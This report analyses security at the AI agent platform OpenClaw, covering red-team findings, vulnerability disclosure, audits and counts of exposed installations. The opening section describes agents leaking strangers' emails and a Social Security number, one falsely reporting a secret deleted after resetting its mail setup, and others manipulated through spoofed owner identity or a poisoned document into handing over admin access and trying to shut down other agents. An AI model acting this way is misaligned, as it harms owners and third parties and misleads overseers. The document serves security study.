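- A researcher who didn't own the agent claimed to be in a hurry and got a list of 124 emails from it, then the text of nine emails that had nothing to do with the researcher.
- Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number from an email. When the same person asked for the whole email, the agent included the number.
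- A researcher asked an agent to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting mail, so it proposed resetting its entire mail setup, and did so after the researcher had approved this twice. The agent reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still on the provider's server, and the owner had to reinstall the mail software.
- A researcher changed their Discord display name to match the owner's and wrote to an agent in a new channel. The agent overwrote its own instruction files and handed over administrative access.

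Shapira's online overview lists ten vulnerabilities and six cases of safe behavior. In one of the six, an agent refused more than 14 versions of a prompt injection, including encoded commands and instructions hidden in images. In another, two agents rejected an email in which someone posing as their owner claimed that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Their check was poor, however, because they relied on the owner's Discord account itself to confirm that nobody had stolen it.

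Steinberger objects that the researchers disabled the guardrails, gave the agents administrator rights and broad access to the command line, used no sandbox, and then presented the results as what users get by default. The study's first version disclosed the unrestricted command line, the administrator rights and the lack of limits on tools, but not that the setup went against OpenClaw's advice. In a later version, Shapira and colleagues added that their settings differed from the defaults and that they had not followed OpenClaw's security recommendations. They now call the setup a "homebrewed multi-agent & multi-user system".

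Part of Steinberger's objection is weak because OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default. The researchers' virtual machines kept the agents away from personal files, which an ordinary installation doesn't do. Giving the agents administrator rights did depart from the usual setup, but it had little to do with the email leak, which required only a mail tool and someone with permission to ask the agent for the emails.

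The stronger part is that the researchers deliberately gave outsiders the access that pairing codes normally prevent. Most of their findings therefore describe what happens after an operator lets in people who shouldn't be trusted. Under OpenClaw's rule, these findings aren't vulnerabilities.

Oddly, copying a display name counts as a vulnerability under this rule if it gets someone past a channel's allowlist, but not if the allowlist lets everyone in and the model misidentifies a stranger as the owner.

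In one case, a researcher persuaded an agent to help write a set of rules in an online document, and later added malicious instructions to the document. The agent then tried to shut down other agents and remove people from Discord. An operator who never shares an agent faces the same danger if the agent follows a document that someone else can edit.

### Should common use count?

The best argument for a broader definition is that OpenClaw's developers know people share agents and have built features for sharing them. The software works in Slack workspaces and Discord groups, and version 2.0 added shared sessions. OpenClaw's blog has since promoted a "Multiplayer" feature for working together and an enterprise edition for sensitive environments. Steinberger writes that companies already use OpenClaw in production. If a foreseeable and encouraged use is dangerous, a warning in the documentation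 mostly shifts blame to people who haven't read it.

The advisory count also doesn't show how many installations are exposed to the internet without authentication. *Red-Teaming Agent Execution Contexts* (2026) cites a news article for the figure that 63% of internet-connected OpenClaw installations lack authentication. The figure doesn't cover the many installations that outsiders can't reach, but if it is even roughly right, many operators face an obvious risk.

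There is a good practical argument for the narrow definition. Operators read an advisory to learn which version fixes a problem, and no version can make it safe to give a stranger control of an agent that reads the operator's mail. If the maintainers published an advisory for every unsafe setup, operators would have trouble finding those that require an update.

A promise to protect users of one agent from each other would also be hard to keep. Shapira and colleagues point out that an agent learns who its owner is from text in the model's context, which another person can imitate. To keep the promise, software outside the model would have to check each person's permissions every time the agent used a tool and track whose request led to each action.

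The narrow definition therefore makes sense for deciding what deserves an advisory, but the number of advisories is a poor measure of the danger to users. The way people commonly use the software has still sometimes influenced its defaults. Fort notes that OpenClaw switched in January 2026 from letting anyone message an agent to requiring approval first. New features can also widen the definition. Once the project promises that the software will enforce roles in shared sessions, for example, a way around those roles counts as a flaw by the project's own standard.

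### Finding and reporting flaws with AI

By mid-February 2026, AISLE's automated system had found 15 of OpenClaw's first 73 published flaws, more than any other contributor. One was critical, nine were high and five were moderate. The 15 included the Nextcloud display-name flaw and one in the iMessage add-on, which trusted every local request. These figures come from a promotional post by AISLE, but Fort counted the credits on public advisories, which others could check. AISLE also helped fix the flaws. Praetorian, another security company, describes a similar system that finds flaws, tests whether an attacker could exploit them, and submits patches.

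Fort contrasts OpenClaw with older projects such as OpenSSL, which experts have examined for decades. OpenClaw was a few months old and few people had audited it, so its flaws were probably easier to find. The result shows that AI could find real flaws quickly, but it is weaker evidence of how AI compares with skilled people who had searched as thoroughly.

The same technology lets people submit reports they don't understand. In January, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for security reports after receiving too many that sounded technical but described nothing exploitable. Steinberger describes a similar problem at OpenClaw. He says that dropping everything to investigate a report was annoying when it happened five times a year, but is unworkable when it happens fifteen times a day.

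According to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet*, AI models without guidance tend to rate every finding as critical, which may explain the many bad "critical" reports. The security consultancy considers duplicates the easiest problem to solve, since even simple AI tools can match reports about the same lines of code, while false alarms and inflated ratings are harder. The most helpful measure was a written description of what a project does and doesn't protect against, which AI tools can read before they report anything.

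According to a maintainer quoted by Trail of Bits, the other AI-written reports that the maintainer receives are usually right about the bug but almost always wrong about the project's security model. The maintainer was discussing another project, but if the same is true of OpenClaw, many of the 746 rejected reports accurately described behavior that its maintainers consider acceptable.

OpenClaw responded by writing down its security model and demanding more from reporters. It says that requiring a proposed fix filters out scanner noise and brings in reports from people who understand the problem. This filter is getting weaker as AI models get better at writing plausible fixes. It also disadvantages people who find a real flaw but can't program, because OpenClaw gives lower priority to reports without a fix. The maintainers use a tool called ClawSweeper to help sort ordinary bug reports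 and proposed changes.

### Agents that write the fixes

AI agents also write some of the patches. In *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) searched the fixes linked to GitHub's reviewed advisories for signs of coding agents. By September 23, they had found 448 advisories with a fix that directly credited an agent, most often Claude. OpenClaw had the most reviewed advisories of any project, with 629, but the 448 come from many projects, so they don't show how many of OpenClaw's fixes were written by AI.

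The true number is probably higher, since developers can use an agent without crediting it. A credit also doesn't show whether the agent wrote the whole patch or only a test.

*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) examined 675 security changes that AI agents had proposed to popular projects by August 2025. Maintainers accepted 52.4% of them. The researchers scanned the code before and after each change and found that 15.4% of the changes introduced at least one new warning.

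A warning isn't a confirmed vulnerability, and more than a third of the warnings were about inefficient text-matching patterns, which can slow a program down. The agents in the study are also more than a year old, and coding agents have improved a great deal since. The study is still a good reason to check what else a patch changes, especially in a project whose maintainers have repeatedly fixed a fault in one place and left it in another.

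Finding flaws is now much faster than repairing them. Trail of Bits and OpenAI run a program called Patch the Planet, which looks for flaws in open-source software and helps fix them. Its public tally lists 2,055 issues in 72 codebases. Maintainers have accepted patches for 472 of these, or 23%, while 1,376 still have no patch. Codex Security, which OpenClaw already uses, may help with such backlogs. OpenAI says the tool can check existing reports and write patches in bulk. People still have to decide whether each patch is right for the project.

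### The Trail of Bits audit

OpenClaw took part in Patch the Planet in 2026 and announced on its blog in September that the audit was complete. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-written summary of that announcement, lists 24 confirmed flaws, of which 2 were high severity, 16 medium, 6 low and none critical. The auditors used OpenAI's Codex to search for flaws, and Trail of Bits staff reviewed the results.

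The flaws had several recurring causes:

- Permissions did not carry over correctly when one request to an agent led to several steps.
- OpenClaw used more than one internal name for the same thing, which led to inconsistent treatment.
- The software checked one file or action and then used another.
- Long-running tasks could keep access that the operator had already withdrawn.

Some of these flaws resemble the Claw Chain races and the mistakes in the messaging allowlists, so the audit adds to the case for handling permissions and identities in shared code.

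The auditors' 27 private advisories covered 24 flaws, so very little of what they submitted was noise. By contrast, the maintainers had published only 41% of all reports to the end of April. This difference is unsurprising because, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), Trail of Bits engineers reproduce each finding, compare it with the project's security model, remove duplicates and correct the severity before a maintainer sees it. OpenClaw's volunteers otherwise have to do this sorting.

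ClawBeat reports that OpenClaw fixed all "actionable" issues in version 2026.8.1 and in 2026.7.33, a long-term support (LTS) release that gets fixes but not the newest features. It is unclear whether the maintainers decided not to fix other issues.

The audit found no critical flaws, which is encouraging, but it may have missed some. Patch the Planet normally offers a project one engineer for one week. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) reports that OpenClaw had more than 80,000 commits by late August, so even a much longer audit could not have covered all the code in depth.

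OpenAI sponsors the program, supplies the AI models and credits, and is one of the OpenClaw Foundation's supporters. It also employs Steinberger, who runs a team called Claw Labs. OpenAI therefore had an interest in showing both that its models find flaws and that OpenClaw is secure. This is little reason to doubt the 24 flaws, since the maintainers had to fix them, but it is a reason to want a second audit by someone else before relying on the finding that there were no critical flaws.

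### Who does the security work and who pays for it

Jamieson O'Reilly, who founded the security company Dvuln, is responsible for security and trust at OpenClaw. The job includes setting up the process for handling reports, overseeing code reviews and checking changes to sensitive code.

Companies provide much of the remaining help. Tencent added full-time maintainers for security, stability and ClawHub, and connected OpenClaw directly with its internal security team. NVIDIA contributed engineers' time, and Microsoft and GitHub helped through a fund for securing open-source projects. OpenAI lets the project use its models, and Blacksmith supplies the computers that run the project's automated tests.

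People who report flaws usually get credit but no money. OpenClaw's security policy rules out a bug bounty, a program that pays for reports, because the project has no budget for one, though its trust page allows occasional payments for serious flaws. Without a regular bounty, people have less reason to submit weak reports in the hope of being paid, but finding flaws is left mainly to volunteers and companies that want publicity.

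Alarming discoveries get more publicity than careful repairs. Steinberger wants researchers to get more credit for finding and fixing a flaw than for filing the report with the scariest title. AISLE's post shows that publicity and repairs can go together, since it advertises the company's fixes as well as its position at the top of the list.

Corporate support may also affect which problems get attention. The companies that help secure OpenClaw have good reason to want each employee's access kept separate, which fits the project's recent emphasis on shared installations. For a person who runs one agent at home, a malicious email is a bigger threat, but the project usually doesn't count that kind of attack as a vulnerability.

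## How fixes and warnings reach users

After OpenClaw's maintainers release a patched version, the gateway on an operator's computer keeps running the old code until the operator installs the update and restarts the gateway. The operator first has to find out about the update and decide that it is worth the risk of breaking something. Many agents run on a rented server or an old desktop that nobody looks at for weeks, so this can take a while. Meanwhile, attackers can read the patch to learn what was wrong with the old version.

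### The timeline of CVE-2026-33579

CVE-2026-33579 let anyone with the pairing permission, the lowest useful permission on a gateway, become its administrator. Pairing lets a person approve new devices, but the gateway should refuse the approval if the new device requests more access than the approver has. GitHub's *GHSA-HC5H-PMR3-3497* (2026) explains that the chat command "/pair approve" did not pass on the approver's own permissions, so the gateway had nothing to compare the request with. Someone with only the pairing permission could therefore approve a device requesting administrator access, including one of their own.

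OpenClaw had fixed a very similar flaw about a week earlier. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-30535*, version 2026.3.22 began comparing the two sets of permissions when an approval came through the gateway's own interface. The chat command reached the same function by another route and skipped the comparison.

VulnCheck's *CVE-2026-33579* (2026) is the official CVE record, and GitHub shows when the project published its advisory. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-33579* (2026) preserves the first version of the record, which had a lower severity score. Claw Times dates Goodin's Ars Technica report, *OpenClaw gives users yet another reason to be freaked out about security* (2026), to April 3.

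| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 23 | VulnCheck reserves the CVE number |
| Sunday, March 29 | OpenClaw releases the fix in version 2026.3.28 and publishes its advisory |
| Tuesday, March 31, 14:10 UTC | VulnCheck publishes the CVE record, with a score of 8.6 |
| Tuesday, March 31, 23:50 UTC | GitHub adds the advisory to its global database |
| Wednesday, April 1 | The US agency CISA records no known exploitation |
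| Friday, April 3 | Ars Technica tells its readers to assume compromise |
| Monday, April 6 | VulnCheck raises the score to 9.4 |

Organizations can reserve CVE numbers in batches, so the first date doesn't prove that anyone knew of the flaw on March 23.

OpenClaw's own advisory was public on Sunday, but people who rely on CVE listings waited two more days. Goodin objects that alert attackers could exploit the flaw in that time, before most users would have known to patch. Developers who rely on GitHub's global database, which feeds automatic alerts about the packages in their projects, waited almost ten hours longer than that. Many home users follow neither the CVE listings nor GitHub's database and probably first heard of the flaw on Friday, if at all.

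The late change in the score may have caused a further delay, because many organizations patch critical flaws within days and allow weeks for the rest. For six days, this flaw's official score was just below the critical threshold of 9.0.

"Assume compromise" was good advice for some operators and excessive for others. An attacker first needed the pairing permission, which a stranger would have had trouble getting on a laptop whose gateway accepted only local connections. CISA also classed the attack as hard to automate. But Blink, a company whose analysis Goodin quotes, warned that any visitor could get the permission on a gateway that was open to the internet without authentication, so the owner of such a gateway had good reason to suspect an intruder.

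Goodin recommends checking the past week's logs for device approvals. A week seems too short, because the gateway's normal interface had the same weakness before 2026.3.22. OSV's *CVE-2026-33579* (2026) lists every earlier release as affected, back to 0.1.0, though probably only because nobody recorded when the flaw began. Operators should also check their list of approved devices, because the patch blocks new approvals of this kind, but an attacker's device that already has administrator access may well keep it.

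### Telling users without telling attackers

Open-source developers usually reveal a flaw when they fix it. The change that fixed CVE-2026-33579 was titled "Pairing: forward caller scopes during approval", which described what had been missing. Even with a vaguer title, an attacker could find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. This used to take skill and patience, but in January an AI agent found OpenClaw's one-click flaw in less than two hours, without a patch to guide it.

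Developers can shorten the dangerous period by preparing a fix in a private copy of the code and making it public only when the release is ready. OpenClaw has not always done this. The fix for the one-click flaw was in the public code two days before operators could install it. The project does coordinate its advisories with its releases. In a February advisory reproduced in Corgea's *OpenClaw has cross-account DM pairing authorization bypass via unscoped pairing store access*, the maintainers filled in the next version number in advance so they could publish the advisory as soon as that version was available. In its code review plan, OpenClaw also promises to fix all critical and high-severity findings before disclosing them, and then to publish a summary.

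A project can also give users no warning. *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (Poireault, 2026) describes a dispute over OpenCode, an open-source coding agent with more than 218,000 GitHub stars. The security company Pillar Security found that a malicious MCP server, which supplies tools to the agent, could run code on a developer's Windows computer while OpenCode was logging in to the server.

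Pillar reported the flaw privately at the end of August 2026, with full instructions for reproducing it. A month later Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, confirmed receiving the report but said malicious MCP servers were "outside their threat model". It nevertheless patched the flaw on September 28, in version 1.18.33, without a CVE or an advisory. Pillar published its findings on October 19 and complained that vulnerability scanners and dependency alerts would not identify the affected installations.

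Anomaly's reply resembles OpenClaw's rule that harm from a trusted plugin isn't a vulnerability. There is a reasonable argument for this, because a developer who connects a coding agent to a server has chosen to trust it to some extent. Pillar's severity score of 9.8 also looks high for an attack that works only after the victim connects to the attacker's server. But people connect to MCP servers to use their tools, and few would expect the login to run code on their own machine.

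Whichever side is right, the dispute over the threat model was a poor reason to stay silent once the code had changed. For three weeks, anyone could learn about the flaw by comparing the two versions, while a developer on 1.18.32 had no particular reason to update. Without changing its position, Anomaly could have added a line to the release notes advising Windows users with remote MCP servers to update promptly.

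Pillar also disputes part of OpenCode's repair, a new check on web addresses that a malicious address could still pass. Pillar considers the crucial step to be the update of an outside package that had passed addresses to the Windows command line unsafely. A user who had heard only about the address check might have misunderstood what made the new version safe.

The delay between a patch and its advisory has become much shorter in the npm registry, according to data Afonso and colleagues collected for their x.js benchmark. For advisories published up to 2018, the median patch came out 162 days before the advisory. By 2021 the gap was 64 days, and since 2023 it has been between one and five days. In 2026, developers released 90% of the patches within the 30 days before the advisory. The share of advisories with no recorded patch also fell, from 70% for those published up to 2018 to 6% in 2026.

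OpenClaw's handling of CVE-2026-33579 therefore looks fairly normal for 2026. But the benchmark covers only four types of flaw. It also starts from published advisories, so it excludes patches released without one, such as OpenCode's, and can't be used to tell whether silent patches have become more common.

Users also depend on advisories being accurate. Afonso and colleagues found 94 cases in which their test exploit still worked on the version the advisory listed as patched. Some of these advisories may name the wrong version. Two packages were still exploitable in their latest releases. One had more than 980,000 downloads a week and the other more than 500,000.

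### What operators have to do

Every version comes with release notes, which are the most complete account of what has changed. But the notes can list dozens of fixes, and operators have to work out which ones affect them. Operators who don't know there is a new version won't see the notes.

An advisory is easier to act on because it concerns a single problem. But the OpenClaw project has published hundreds of them, and operators have to watch the list themselves because GitHub's automatic alerts only reach developers who include OpenClaw in their own projects. Most people install it as a finished program.

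OpenClaw also has a built-in check, which operators start by typing `openclaw security audit --deep`. OpenClaw lists five things to verify with it:

- strangers can't message the agent without approval
- each channel has a list of permitted senders
- commands don't run with full access unless the operator wants that
- the gateway accepts only local connections or requires authentication
- the agent's working folder contains no passwords or keys

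These are all settings, and an operator could get every one of them right in version 2026.3.24 and still have the pairing flaw, so the check does not replace updating. The check is more useful against dangers that no patch removes, such as a gateway left open to the internet. The operator has to know that the command exists, run it again after changing the setup, and understand the results. The third item is worth checking even on a new installation, because OpenClaw's own pages are inconsistent about whether commands need approval by default.

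Long-term support (LTS) releases, such as the one that carried the repairs from the Trail of Bits audit, leave out the newest features. Because less changes in each release, cautious operators should be more willing to update promptly, but they still have to choose the LTS series and install each release. Maintainers also have to copy each fix into older code, and they could forget to do so.

LTS releases also make version numbers harder to interpret. The CVE record for the pairing flaw marks everything below 2026.3.28 as affected. Suppose the maintainers fix a later flaw in both the regular version 2026.11.3 and 2026.9.37, an LTS release based on September's software. If the record for that flaw marks everything below 2026.11.3 as affected, a scanner that relies on it would report the repaired 2026.9.37 as vulnerable. To prevent this, the record would have to list the fixed version in each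 series.

Installing every update immediately can also expose users to malicious code. Zheng and colleagues report that in early 2026 an attacker stole the publishing credentials for Axios, a package that many JavaScript programs use, and released a malicious version. Installing it downloaded a program that gave the attacker remote control of the computer, and machines running OpenClaw were among those affected. OpenClaw's security roadmap lists signed releases and monthly security updates as goals. Signed releases would help operators check that an update to OpenClaw itself is genuine, but they wouldn't have revealed that the Axios package was malicious.

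### Warnings to novices

The project has told some people not to use the software. Nexairi Mentis quotes the project calling OpenClaw "far too dangerous" for users who can't manage security from the command line. In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, a report from the security company Bitsight, Cruz notes that the creator also says it isn't safe for everyone.

This warning is honest, but it conflicts with a main reason for the software's success, which is its appeal to people without programming skills. Version 2.0 simplified the installation, so a novice can now get an agent running without the difficulties that might have discouraged them.

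Zheng and colleagues describe three obstacles for novice users. Many don't understand the warning, because it is written for specialists. Those who do understand it may not know how to respond, and those who know the right step may lack the technical ability to carry it out. The paper's remedy is a skill called Aegis4All, which audits an installation, enforces some rules and guides the user through repairs. This could help with the second and third obstacles. But novices would have to trust a skill written by strangers, and they are the users least able to tell a real security skill from a fake one.

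### Forks and hosted versions

Most of OpenClaw's forks on GitHub are probably idle copies that somebody made to propose a change, but some are products with their own users. A fork gets OpenClaw's fixes only when its maintainer copies them over, which becomes harder as the two programs' code diverges. Its users therefore have to follow the fork's announcements as well as OpenClaw's.

Scanners can also miss forks. The CVE record for the pairing flaw lists the affected software as the npm package openclaw, so a product that contains the same code under another name wouldn't match. Independent programs such as ZeroClaw, which is written in a different programming language, can't use OpenClaw's patches and need their own if they have the same flaw.

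The provider of a hosted version can install a fix for all its customers at once, which greatly helps people who would never have installed it themselves. But customers then depend on the provider to act quickly, and may be unable to see which version they are using. They also trust the provider with their credentials. Poireault reports that an October 2026 breach of OpenCode's Console, a hosted service through which teams share access to AI models, exposed keys that users had stored there.

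### How many installations are exposed

Researchers can scan the internet for addresses that respond like an OpenClaw gateway, but they can't count installations on private networks. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports 21,639 exposed instances on January 31, 2026. The company searched for dashboards titled "Moltbot Control" and "clawdbot Control", which use the project's two earlier names, so it would have missed any dashboard that already used the new name.

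Counts of exposed OpenClaw instances vary with the method used. According to Techzine, the security company SecurityScorecard found 24,034 instances by page title and 40,214 by the small icon that browsers show for a site, while 23,505 had an active control panel. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that the 40,214 instances shared 28,663 internet addresses. Soon afterwards, the reported total passed 135,000, according to Constantinescu's *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (2026). For the end of March, longform.social cites a much lower count from Censys.

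| Date in 2026 | Source | Exposed instances | What the number includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 31 | Censys | 21,639 | Dashboards with either of the two earlier names |
| January 27 to February 8 | Cruz | Over 30,000 | Everything seen during 13 days |
| Early February | Infosecurity Magazine | 40,214 | SecurityScorecard's results, before its total rose further |
| February 12 | Constantinescu | Over 135,000 | A later total from SecurityScorecard |
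| March 31 | longform.social | 63,070 | Live instances that Censys recognized by how the application responds |
| Not given | Li and colleagues | Over 500,000 | A reported total of internet-facing instances |

longform.social compares the February peak with the March count and concludes that exposure fell by about 53% in six weeks. The comparison is unsound because the two numbers come from different companies with different methods. Censys's own counts nearly tripled between January 31 and March 31, although Censys had also changed its method. The true number may have risen and then fallen, but these figures can't establish it.

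An exposed instance isn't necessarily vulnerable. eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* notes that most of the instances in the January count required a token, so a stranger could reach the login but not the agent. Li and colleagues report more than 500,000 internet-facing instances, of which an attacker could directly exploit about 15,000, or 3%.

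Estimates of the vulnerable share vary even for SecurityScorecard's 40,214 OpenClaw instances. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 63% were vulnerable, but links only 1,493, fewer than 4%, to known vulnerabilities. HEAL Security reports that 15,200 were open to remote code execution. Infosecurity Magazine also reports that SecurityScorecard linked 549 instances to earlier breaches, but this doesn't show that anyone broke in through OpenClaw.

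The meaning of the 63% figure probably changed from "vulnerable" to "without authentication" as people repeated it, though the matching percentages could be a coincidence. Blink, as quoted by Goodin, said that 63% of 135,000 instances ran without authentication. That would mean about 85,000 agents were open to anybody, which contradicts the observation that most exposed instances required a token. The lower estimates are therefore a safer guide to how many agents a stranger could simply take over.

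Scans also give a rough idea of how many people run old versions. In early February, 78% of the exposed instances SecurityScorecard found still showed the name Clawdbot or Moltbot on their dashboards, according to HEAL Security. Their operators had probably not installed the late-January version that fixed the one-click flaw, though it had been out for less than two weeks. The share could have been much lower among people who used their agents every day, since exposed servers may include many abandoned experiments.

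An old version is unsafe even if its gateway can't be reached from the internet, because the one-click flaw also worked on computers that accepted only local connections. No internet scan can count those computers.

### Precautions that users recommend to each other

Users also learn about security from other users. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) of York University in Canada studied these discussions. They collected more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026 and used two language models to pick out 1,218 that might concern security. After reading these, they kept the 162 that described a concrete security concern, fewer than one in 150 of the posts collected. They also kept 180 of the 358 issues labeled as security-related in OpenClaw's GitHub repository. Of these, 43 were still open.

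The researchers sorted the problems using a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. Of the 521 weaknesses they identified, 35% involved poor access control, 18% exposed data and 17% injection. These weaknesses come from reports by users and developers, and nobody tested whether an attacker could exploit each one. One user complained that an agent had sent Discord and Instagram messages without permission. Another user's agent got stuck repeating a task overnight and used about two million tokens in six hours.

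From the comments under the Reddit posts, Akhond and colleagues extracted 543 suggestions and divided them into seven groups.

| Precaution | Share of suggestions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the agent's access | 27% | Give it a GitHub token that can only propose changes |
| Isolate it from the computer | 17% | Run it in a container with read-only permissions |
| Monitor what it does | 14% | Keep a record of its actions that people can check later |
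| Be careful with skills and plugins | 12% | Write your own skills |
| Protect credentials | 10% | Keep real passwords out of experiments |
| Require human approval | 10% | Have it ask before it changes anything |
| Reduce network exposure | 10% | Keep the gateway off the public internet |

The percentages measure how often people gave each piece of advice, not how well it works. The most common suggestion, limiting the agent's access, is a good one because it reduces the harm from a flaw, a malicious skill or an injected email. None of the seven groups is about installing updates, although some comments within them may mention it. Reddit users seem to think of security mainly as setting up the agent well. A good setup protects them against flaws that nobody has patched yet, but they won't learn from it that a safeguard they rely on is broken.

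### Official warnings and restrictions

Governments mostly repeated technical warnings to a wider audience. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-33579* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, republishes the description and score of the pairing flaw. Techzine reports that Belgium's cybersecurity center warned about three serious flaws that OpenClaw had patched in January. Some organizations also passed warnings on to their own members. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* told readers to update because of the one-click flaw and noted that widespread exploitation had not been confirmed.

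Other agencies asked whether people should use such agents at all and, if so, under what conditions. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, described OpenClaw's security as not yet mature. It passed on Microsoft's advice to run agents in an isolated environment with as few permissions as possible, and to be ready to reset the whole system and replace its credentials. Six official bodies, including CISA, the US National Security Agency and Australia's cybersecurity center, issued joint guidance urging care in adopting AI agents, according to Zheng and colleagues. Such advice stays useful longer than a notice about one version, but following it takes considerable skill. A company's IT department can manage it more easily than someone running an agent at home.

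China's national computer emergency team published an alert about serious risks in OpenClaw, and in March 2026 the authorities restricted the software's use in state bodies and banks. Such a restriction works even if employees never read an advisory. Some private employers imposed their own restrictions. Goodin reports that an executive at Meta told staff to keep OpenClaw off their work laptops or risk being fired.

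The Chinese restrictions came during a rush to install the software. Li and colleagues cite a 1,436% rise in traffic from Chinese internet addresses in one month. The restrictions covered state bodies and banks but not the many people setting up agents at home. Workplace bans can also push employees to run agents on personal computers that are logged in to their work accounts, and no IT department will patch those computers.
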